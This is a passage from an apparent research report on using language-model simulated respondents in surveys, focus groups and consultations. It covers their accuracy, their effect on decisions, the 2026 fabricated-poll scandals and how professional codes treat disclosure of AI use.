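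A group therefore needs its own human respondents. If only 12 of the 200 customers are rural women over 55, the typical sampling error for that group on an evenly split question is about 14 points. If simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.3, rectification reduces that error only slightly.

A company that has an accurate human result for the whole population can also use it to improve simulated estimates for groups. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for 20 groups in US polls were as accurate on average as samples of 27 people from each group. When the prompt included the real overall result, they were as accurate as samples of 163. Much of this improvement occurs because a model's error for a group resembles its error for everyone. If the real overall figure is 50 percent and the model estimates 58 percent for everyone and 63 percent for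 a group, a better estimate for the group is 50 + (63 − 58) = 55 percent. These accuracy figures are averages over many groups and questions, and a model that stereotypes a particular group can still misjudge how much that group differs from the whole population.

Rectification corrects the average but leaves each simulated answer unchanged. People in the diet survey averaged 1,766 calories a day. The simulated intake differed from the matched person's real intake by an average of 815 calories with the best method and more than 1,200 with prompts based on demographics. Even with an accurate corrected average, a company cannot use the simulated answers to decide which customers to contact or quote them as things customers might say. It also needs a separate correction for each relation between answers, such as the effect of income on interest in a product, and Wei and Zhu found that these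 corrections usually brought smaller gains than corrections to averages.

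## What happens to decisions when organisations rely on these methods?

How much harm an error does depends on the decision. Suppose a gym with 2,000 members wants to know how many would pay for swimming lessons. The true figure is 40 percent, but a simulation gives 50 percent.

| Decision | With the true figure | With the simulated figure |
|---|---|---|
| Offer lessons if at least 30% are interested | Offer them | Offer them |
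| Offer lessons if at least 45% are interested | Don't offer them | Offer them |
| Hire one instructor per 100 interested members | 8 instructors | 10 instructors |
| Offer lessons or yoga, when the simulation also raises interest in yoga from 35% to 45% | Lessons | Lessons |

The same ten-point error reverses one decision, makes another more expensive and leaves two unchanged. If the gym would offer the lessons whatever the survey found, even a perfectly accurate survey would not help it decide.

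### Choosing between two products

Companies often use simulations to choose between product concepts. If the simulated scores and the concepts' real appeal follow a bivariate normal distribution, which is a bell curve in two dimensions, the chance of putting two randomly chosen concepts in the right order depends only on the correlation r:

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If simulated and real scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the chance that they rank two randomly chosen options in the same order is about 86 percent. The chance falls to 67 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and guessing gives 50 percent. The Colgate study's correlation of 0.72 gives 76 percent.

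These figures are averages over all pairs of concepts, including very unequal ones. The next table gives the chance for pairs with a known difference in appeal, measured in standard deviations across all the concepts:

| Real difference | r = 0.5 | r = 0.72 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 56% | 61% |
| 1 | 66% | 77% | 93% |
| 2 | 79% | 93% | Over 99% |

When the options are close, even a method with a correlation of 0.9 is not much better than chance at picking the best one. Final choices are often close because the company has already dropped its weakest ideas. Picking the slightly worse of two similar products usually does little harm, but in an election a difference of one percentage point can decide who governs.

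Poor sales will show a company that a simulation led it to launch a bad product, but no sales figures will show what it lost by dropping a good one. A company that judges its simulation only by the products it launched will therefore overlook the good ones it rejected.

### When is a human survey worth its price?

A human survey is worth buying if it improves the decision by more than it costs:

net value = (survey's chance of the right choice − simulation's chance) × difference in profit − cost of the survey

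Suppose the simulation picks the more profitable of two products 67 percent of the time and a human survey does so 86 percent of the time. The survey costs $20,000, Gligorić's figure for a four-week survey. The profits are invented:

| Decision | Difference in profit | Expected gain from the survey | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline of one email | $5,000 | $950 | −$19,050 |
| Seasonal flavour | $100,000 | $19,000 | −$1,000 |
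| National launch | $1,000,000 | $190,000 | $170,000 |

The survey pays for itself when the difference in profit exceeds about $105,000. Morris and colleagues give a price of less than five dollars per interview, so 500 interviews would cost under $2,500. If they were as accurate as the more expensive survey, they would pay for themselves at a difference of about $13,000.

The result depends heavily on the accuracy of the human survey, which can also be wrong about what people will buy. If the $20,000 survey picked the better product only 72 percent of the time, the threshold would rise to $400,000. A company rarely knows how accurate its simulation is for a new product, but it can repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values. If the survey is worth buying across the whole range, the company does not need to know the simulation's exact accuracy.

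### How uncertainty disappears from reports

A result usually passes through several people before anyone acts on it. An analyst might write, "In a simulation of 5,000 customers, which we have not compared with real answers, 54 percent preferred design A." A manager then writes "54 percent of customers prefer design A (±1.4 points)" on a slide, and the board paper reads "Customers prefer design A", so the board cannot tell that no customers took part.

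Readers of the Axios article that cited Aaru's survey were at first in the same position. If a language model writes the board paper, it may remove more qualifications, as Peters and Chin-Yee found when models summarised scientific papers.

The margin of error reported for a simulated survey leaves out the simulation's bias, and this omission can change a decision. Suppose a simulation of 5,000 voters puts a candidate five points ahead. The usual formula, which ignores bias, gives a margin of ±2.8 points for the lead. That implies a more than 99.9 percent chance that the candidate is ahead.

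In Verasight's Senate test, the typical error in the simulated lead was 8.3 points. If the new simulation's errors are as large and equally likely in either direction, the 95 percent range is about ±16 points and the chance of being ahead is 73 percent. A party that relied on the first calculation might move its money to another state, while one that used the second would probably keep campaigning. The usual formula is too optimistic for human polls as well. Polling averages had a typical error of 6.4 points in the same races, which would make the chance of being ahead 78 percent.

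Readers may not be able to tell from the writing that a model produced a report. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 people who had some training in statistics or computer science, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. They judged abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions: the original, written before ChatGPT existed; the original edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B; and a version the same model wrote from the rest of the paper. The researchers told about half of the participants which version they were reading and asked the others to guess.

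Participants guessed correctly in 35 of 98 cases, or 36 percent, when chance would give 33 percent. They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts that the model had written from scratch, and thought a person had written 20 of the 33 without help. One participant praised such an abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher".

Participants also rated each abstract's trustworthiness from −2 to 2:

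| Version | Average trust, authorship disclosed | Average trust, authorship hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Edited by the model | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by the model | 0.54 | 0.51 |

When the researchers showed all three versions together, 55 percent of the informed participants preferred the edited one, while the others had no clear favourite. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself increases trust. The table supports this for the first two versions, but trust in the fully model-written abstracts was almost the same with or without disclosure. Akpinar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosing AI use reduced trust across 13 experiments, so the effect probably depends on the setting.

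The experiment used abstracts, and nobody asked the participants to check them for factual errors, so it does not show how a manager would react to a summary of customer interviews. But if trained readers cannot recognise a model's work in their own field, an organisation should not expect a board to. The organisation needs to label such results "simulated" or "summarised by AI" wherever they appear.

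### Simulated focus groups in politics

A focus group is a discussion among a few people, typically six to ten, that a researcher observes. Political parties use focus groups to learn how voters think and to test campaign messages. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for when a party may simulate these groups. They base their argument on earlier research and report no new experiment.

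Its main distinction is between understanding voters and choosing among options that the party already has. In a real discussion, people change their minds, defer to one another or fall silent, and these reactions are part of what the researcher wants to observe. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift away from their personas and leave out minority views. Novelli and colleagues therefore rule out simulation for understanding voters, however low the stakes. For choosing among options, the evidence required rises with the risk:

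| Use | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Learning how voters form and defend their views | A human focus group |
| Internal brainstorming | Simulated voters, even without data on real people |
| Choices that are easy to reverse, such as scheduling | A simulation based on real data, preferably checked with people |
| Paid advertising and voter targeting | A simulation checked with people to decide what to test, then a test on people before the launch |

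The paper illustrates the rules with an invented campaign that has three messages. In a simulation, message A gets the most engagement and message C very little, so the party drops C. Human focus groups then raise doubts about A that did not appear in the simulation, and the party chooses B.

The example shows why a party should test its favourite message on people. But Novelli and colleagues treat the first step as risk-free because the results stay inside the party, even though dropping C is a decision. If the simulation was wrong about C, the later focus groups cannot reveal the error because they never see C. The party could reduce this risk by also showing the focus groups one or two rejected messages.

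Simulations may also change how a party argues internally. Because they are cheap, a faction can run several versions and report only the one it likes, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". If each version is equally likely to rank any of the three messages first, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions favours the faction's message is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 percent. Real versions often share the same errors, so the chance could be much lower or higher. Novelli and colleagues recommend recording how each simulation was designed and having different teams commission and interpret it.

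Novelli and colleagues also worry that staff who rely on simulations will lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm. One objection is that people said the same about calculators. They reply that learning to interpret a discussion takes years of practice, and that a party cannot rebuild the skill in the middle of a crisis. They accept that a party with no tradition of such research might be better off with a simulation than with nothing. The paper does not measure any loss of skill, so this remains a plausible concern.

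In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, says that human focus groups have left out both poor and rich people and included too many white, educated, middle-class ones. She thinks simulated voters are even less representative of the public. Her main concern is that leaders will adopt a model's version of public opinion and repeat it to the public, which may then come to believe it.

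Some writers for campaign professionals support limited use of simulated voters. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, imagines a campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters think on the morning after a debate. The answer might be right, but no voter gave it. Porter considers plausible answers more dangerous than absurd ones, because a campaign would ignore an absurd one. He accepts that simulations can be useful predictions, but thinks political opinions are harder to simulate than opinions about household products, which can stay the same for months.

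### Few real decisions are public

There is little public evidence of what decisions organisations have based on simulated respondents. Companies and parties seldom publish internal research, and those that made a bad choice have little reason to admit it. Stromer-Galley told Karpas that she would not be surprised if a few Senate campaigns experimented with simulated voters in 2026, and that she expects them to be the next major tool in the 2028 presidential election.

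Organisations have been more open about AI summaries. Examples include the water industry review in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses and the diabetes programme that Ronaghi and colleagues studied. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of the final decision with the one a fully human analysis would have supported.

The test by Chen and colleagues is closer to such a comparison. Simulations often picked the wrong group to target, but the test used existing survey data, and no real campaign depended on the result.

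### How invented polls spread in 2026

Two scandals during the 2026 US election campaign, both involving companies that invented poll results, show how organisations act on numbers that nobody has verified. AAPOR (2026) described the responses in the first case as "simply made up". Morris (2026) notes, as a general point, that AI tools make it trivial to fabricate a poll's results and paperwork, but none of the published accounts establishes that a language model produced either company's data. The cases are therefore evidence about how numbers spread, not about the accuracy of simulated respondents.

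The first company, Median Strategies, published at least three invented polls in August. One showed Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her rival. Her campaign shared it on social media as a sign of momentum, and the California Post covered it. The Associated Press describes the case in *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (ABC News, 2026). The New York Times and the poll aggregator 50+1 excluded the polls because Median had not disclosed basic information and did not answer their questions. Mary Radcliffe, 50+1's head of research, told the Associated Press that she might have accepted the polls if the company had invented plausible answers.

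Another company, Wedgewood Polls, had been giving plausible answers since June. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) reports that Wedgewood supplied two names. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of the two people had worked in polling, and it reviewed the company's stated methods. The New York Times asked similar questions and also got answers (Greenwood, 2026, *'It's Misinformation'*). FiftyPlusOne and the Times then both listed Wedgewood's polls.

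Wedgewood shared raw data with 50+1 on October 15. Five days later, after 50+1 had examined the data and asked for comment, Wedgewood admitted that it had invented almost everything it published, apart from one poll in Nebraska. The polls had been part of election coverage for about four months. *The Polling Pretenders* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that exposing them cost 50+1 about $900.

By then, AI services were repeating Wedgewood's numbers. For its report *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) asked seven services, including ChatGPT and ordinary Google Search, questions that voters commonly ask about 63 close races. Of the 151,872 answers collected between July 24 and October 20, 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll. That is only 0.6 percent, but the quotes covered 15 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of data collection.

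None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited tables on sites that collect polls, such as 270toWin, which appeared in 481 of the 869 answers. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the figures 298 times, ChatGPT 258 times, Claude 147 times and Gemini 13 times. Error rates can't be calculated from the published counts because they do not include how many answers each service gave in total.

The services repeated a mistake that experienced poll analysts had also made, because nobody had yet exposed the company. But the services' answers made the mistake seem more credible. Of 122 answers about races in Georgia, 34 described Wedgewood's poll as the most recent one, and none of the answers that the organisation reviewed cast doubt on the company.

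The invented poll numbers may have changed people's decisions. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator seeking a Democratic nomination, fell to single digits in a Wedgewood poll in late June. According to Greenwood, McMorrow said that her fundraising then "dried up" and that journalists began calling to ask whether she would withdraw. She left the race before the primary. It is hard to know how much the poll contributed, since donors may have had other reasons. However, they had no easy way to tell it from a real poll.

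An openly simulated poll could spread in the same way as a fabricated one. Tables of polls typically list the pollster, date, sample size and result. Unless the table also shows that the respondents were simulated, a chatbot or donor relying on it will miss this, even if the original report clearly disclosed it.

### Testing a questionnaire and replacing a consultation

Testing a draft questionnaire is one of the safest uses of simulated respondents. If their answers suggest that a question has two meanings, the researcher can easily reword it, and a later test with people may still reveal problems the simulation missed. Simulated answers often reflect more knowledge than real respondents have, as Peng and colleagues found with digital twins, so a model may give sensible answers to a question that confuses people. A simulated test that finds no faults therefore doesn't show that the questionnaire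 has none.

Replacing a consultation with a simulation is much riskier. Suppose a council wants to close a bus route. A simulation might correctly predict that 70 percent of residents will object, but it would probably not reveal that some patients have no other way to reach a clinic, because this may never have appeared in the model's training text. Residents also have a claim to be heard on a decision that affects them, and even a perfectly accurate prediction of their answers would not satisfy that claim.

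*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a study based on participants in South Korea's Shin-Kori deliberation about nuclear power, argues against replacing the public with simulated participants in policy decisions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) presents a new way to simulate surveys but also advises against replacing real ones, especially for groups that rarely appear in training data. It also warns that people might use simulated publics to test manipulative messages or pass off the answers as real opinion.

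Using AI to summarise a real consultation is different from simulating one, because residents still take part and officials can go back to the original responses. The council should still check those responses for rare views that the summary left out. If few bus passengers reply, it could use a simulation to improve the questions and then interview people at the stops.

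## What do professional codes require?

A professional code is a set of rules that researchers accept when they join an association. It is not a law, and an association can usually discipline only its own members. The main codes for market researchers and pollsters now cover AI.

### The ICC/Esomar Code

Esomar, a worldwide association for market and opinion researchers, shares an international code with the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The 2025 revision (ICC/Esomar, 2025) is the first since 2016. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise the code.

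The ICC/Esomar code is mandatory for Esomar's members and for members of other associations that adopt it. It also nominally applies to everyone else involved in research, including clients and people who run their own studies on self-service platforms. Clients must make sure their contractors know and follow it.

The code defines synthetic data as information generated to replicate the characteristics of real-world data. It defines a synthetic persona as "a digital representation of a person" that mimics the behaviour, preferences and characteristics of real people or groups. This definition is closer to a simulated respondent than to what this report has so far called a persona. The term also covers some AI interviewers, because the code requires researchers to tell participants at the start if a synthetic persona is collecting their data.

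Article 7 of the code covers work for clients. Researchers must tell the client when they plan to use AI to compile or analyse data, or to report or interpret the findings, and must state the extent of human oversight. The article explicitly includes synthetic data and synthetic personas. Researchers must reflect the target group as accurately as possible, be open about gaps in the data, and give the client enough technical information to assess the validity of the results. If the client asks, they must allow independent checks of data quality.

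Article 9 requires researchers and clients who publish findings to disclose whether AI or synthetic data "played a significant role", and how far people oversaw the work. The code does not define "significant", so a publisher has some discretion that Article 7 does not give to a researcher working for a client. Researchers and clients must also ensure that published results are not misleading.

Nearly all the rules in these articles are obligations. One of the few recommendations is that the parties write compliance with the code into their contracts.

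The Insights Association's *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026), which applies to members of this US trade association, defines "must" as an obligation and "should" as a recommended practice. Members must disclose which AI tools they use, including the model and version, what they use them for, and whether the data are synthetic. They must also clearly distinguish AI-generated data from data from people, and oversee the results. Other rules are less clearly binding because they use "should" in a list headed "Researchers must", including the rule that personal data "should not" go into AI training data without informed consent.

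### How associations adopt and enforce a code

National associations apply the ICC/Esomar Code to their own members. The Market Research Society of India began doing so on April 1, 2026, according to Campaign India's *MRSI adopts ICC/ESOMAR 2025 Code to strengthen ethical research*. The society's Professional Standards Committee, which is responsible for disciplinary action, includes people from the research company Ipsos India and the consumer goods companies Nestlé India and Godrej.

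The articles of the ICC/Esomar Code list no penalties, but refusing to cooperate with an investigation is itself a breach. The Insights Association does list its sanctions:

| Sanction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Warning | Private notice |
| Reprimand | Published criticism |
| Suspension | Loss of membership for at least one year |
| Expulsion | Loss of membership for at least two years |

A member can appeal to the association's board. The listed sanctions do not include fines, so their effect depends on how much clients care about membership.

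### AAPOR's code and its task force's advice

The task force report on AI by Rothschild and colleagues is advisory. AAPOR's Executive Council commissioned and accepted it, but the opinions in it are the authors' own. AAPOR (2026) released the report on May 8 and set up an AI subcommittee to continue the work.

At that point, the report's basic disclosure rules were also part of a proposed revision of AAPOR's code of ethics, and AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters* (2026) gives May 26 as the last day for members to vote on it. Members approved the revision, so they now have to follow these rules, which appear in AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists the same items for the Transparency Initiative, its programme for organisations that commit to disclosing their methods.

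The task force describes three uses of simulated respondents:

- **Testing a questionnaire before fieldwork.** Repeated simulated interviews can reveal, for example, a combination of answers that sends people round in a loop.
- **Filling in missing answers.** Statisticians already do this with models whose assumptions a reader can inspect, but a language model fills the gaps in ways that nobody can trace. The risk grows when the human data contain few or no members of the group in question.
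- **Generating all the data.** The usual framework for judging surveys, total survey error, assumes human respondents, so it does not fit a dataset without any.

Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate AI separately for each task. A good result on one task may not carry over to another, and a model that worked well last year may not work well now. They also warn against relying only on language models to check other language models.

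The report has two levels of disclosure:

| Level | What researchers report |
|---|---|
| Required | What AI did, whether and how people checked it, and the number of human respondents |
| Enhanced | Model and version, prompts, settings, dates of use, known biases and the reason for choosing the model |

The enhanced level remains mostly advice, although the task force urges journals to require it for publication. In May, the task force was also developing an online form that should take a few minutes to complete. Researchers could use their answers to write a methods statement.

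Rothschild and colleagues recommend against reporting the number of AI instances, because it is little help in judging bias or data quality. Yet their example statement for a simulated study opens by reporting that the results are based on 500 synthetic responses, which readers could easily mistake for a sample size. The statement's explanation that simulated responses cannot have a margin of error is more helpful.

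### Is a disclosed simulation a fabricated poll?

AAPOR's code forbids members to fabricate or falsify data. On October 21, the day after Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing its data, AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication of data in any polling or public opinion research. After the Median Strategies case in August, it had objected that "no individuals responded to survey questions", which is also true of a fully simulated sample.

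The code nevertheless allows researchers to include simulated answers in a study if they identify them as AI-generated and explain how they produced them. Researchers may not count simulated respondents as participants. They should not call such data a "poll" or "survey", because these words imply that most of the data came from people.

Presenting simulated answers as those of real people would break these labelling rules. It would also seem to count as fabrication, since it would mislead readers in the same way, although the code does not define the term.

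### Pew's stricter rule

An organisation can set stricter rules for itself. Pew Research Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion, even with a label. Its staff choose the topics, write the reports and review them. Pew never gives open, public AI tools information that identifies respondents. When it makes "meaningful use" of AI in research, such as coding open-ended answers, it describes this in the report's methodology section.

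Pew created simulated respondents for its own experiment, so its rule evidently covers what Pew reports as public opinion, not tests of the method. The policy is also voluntary. Pew updated it in September 2026 and can change it again without outside approval.

### Two cases

Suppose a charity publishes a "poll of 1,000 adults" on a sugar tax. An agency interviewed 600 people and simulated the other 400. Of these, 60 percent of the people and 45 percent of the simulated respondents supported the tax, so the charity reports 54 percent support (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 45).

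In the second case, an agency interviews 40 customers for a bank. A language model sorts their comments into themes and writes a summary. The agency sends the summary to the bank, and nobody publishes it.

The table shows the main things that the agency must disclose about AI under each code:

| Code | Charity's published poll | Bank's internal report |
|---|---|---|
| ICC/Esomar | Data source, sampling and method; AI's significant role; extent of human oversight | Use of AI in analysis and writing; extent of human oversight; limitations |
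| AAPOR | That 600 respondents were human and the rest were not; how the agency simulated them; whether and how people checked the output | Use of AI to code the interviews, with the software's name; whether and how people checked the output |
| Insights Association | AI's purpose and technique; model and version; data source; which data are simulated | AI's purpose and technique; model and version; data source |

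Calling the study a "poll of 1,000 adults" would break AAPOR's code because only 600 of the respondents were people. The agency could perhaps still call it a poll, since people were the primary source of the data, but it should not do so if all 1,000 respondents were simulated. AAPOR also requires researchers to disclose instructions given to chatbots, which probably include the prompt for the simulated respondents.

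Even with these disclosures, readers might not learn that 60 percent of the real people supported the tax. Neither AAPOR nor ICC/Esomar explicitly requires separate results for human and simulated respondents. The Insights Association requires researchers to clearly distinguish the two kinds of data, which could mean reporting separate results, but the agency might argue that a footnote is enough.

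The codes also cover internal work such as the bank's report. AAPOR's disclosure rules apply whether researchers release results to a client or to the public. ICC/Esomar count a company's own departments as clients, so the rule would also apply if the bank's research team had written the summary for its marketing department. The agency must keep the transcripts confidential and use them with AI only in a secure, controlled environment.

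The codes differ when people analyse the interviews and the model only writes up their findings. The ICC/Esomar code still requires the agency to tell the bank that it used a model. Rothschild and colleagues think this disclosure is generally unnecessary because readers can inspect the finished report. But readers who have only the report cannot see what it leaves out or overgeneralises, so the ICC/Esomar rule is safer for the bank.

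None of the three codes specifically requires anyone to check the summary for missing views. The statement "a researcher reviewed the output" would describe the oversight, but the bank would have to ask whether the researcher went back to all 40 interviews or only read the final page.

If the bank's managers later misrepresent the findings and an AAPOR member at the agency notices, the member has to correct the error and try to reach everyone who saw it. This rule could help when a cautious finding reaches the board without its qualifications, though the agency may never see the board paper.

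### Can a buyer judge validity from the disclosure?

None of the codes sets a maximum error for a simulation. The AAPOR code requires members to use methods that are fit for purpose, but does not specify how accurate a method must be.

AAPOR enforces disclosure separately from accuracy. In an earlier case, it found that the polling firm Strategic Vision had violated its code by withholding information about response rates, weighting and estimation. Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure* quotes Stephen Blumberg, chair of AAPOR's standards committee, as saying that the investigation "in no way" addressed the polls' accuracy. Whether a firm follows the disclosure rules therefore doesn't establish whether its results are correct.

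The ICC/Esomar code comes closest to requiring evidence of accuracy, because clients must receive enough information to assess the validity of the results. For a simulation, this arguably means a comparison with real people's answers to the same question. But the code does not mention one, and a vendor could argue that describing its method is enough.

AAPOR's rule on validation is also easy to satisfy, because researchers can link to an earlier validation or to the platform provider's own documents, or state that the information is unknown. In a report about coffee, a vendor could link to a good validation result on presidential approval, despite the task force's warning.

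Disclosure can also be false, as Wedgewood's was. After the first fabricated polls, Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne told PBS Wisconsin that she has to trust people to answer her questions "in good faith". FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood only after examining its raw data, so a buyer who can examine the raw data is better placed than one who receives only a methods statement. AAPOR members expect one another to share datasets on request, but researchers may withhold them for up to a year.

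Professional codes are harder to enforce against companies outside the associations. An association cannot expel a software company that sells simulated respondents if the company never joined, and the AAPOR task force's framework imposes no requirements on vendors. After the August case, the Insights Association called for "consequences for misconduct", according to Research Live's *Insights Association calls for vigilance after fake US polls*, but its sanctions apply only to members.

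Buyers and publishers can also impose consequences. In August, FiftyPlusOne removed The Public Sentiment Institute's existing polls and permanently banned its future data after the institute admitted inventing some respondents' vote choices. This penalty did not depend on membership of any association. In Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, Judith Passingham, who supervised the code's revision, says the code will work only if everyone who commissions research insists on it before accepting bids.

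### The argument for flexible principles

Supporters of broad principles argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. AAPOR (2026) has dropped its fixed five-year review cycle and plans to review its code more often because AI is changing so quickly. Esomar's supporters say self-regulation can respond faster than legislation, although nine years passed between the last two versions of Esomar's code.

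A single accuracy threshold would also be a poor rule. The same error can be harmless in one decision and serious in another, as in the gym example, and vendors could pass by choosing easy questions, such as presidential approval.

These are good reasons not to set a maximum error, but they do not explain why researchers should be free to leave the error out of their reports. A code could require anyone who reports a simulated result to state how far it was from people's answers to the same question, or to say that nobody had checked. Buyers could then decide how much error they can accept. A check with 200 interviews would cost less than $1,000 at the price Morris and colleagues give for Verasight's panel. That many interviews would be enough to reveal a 15-point error, but not to measure a three-point one reliably.
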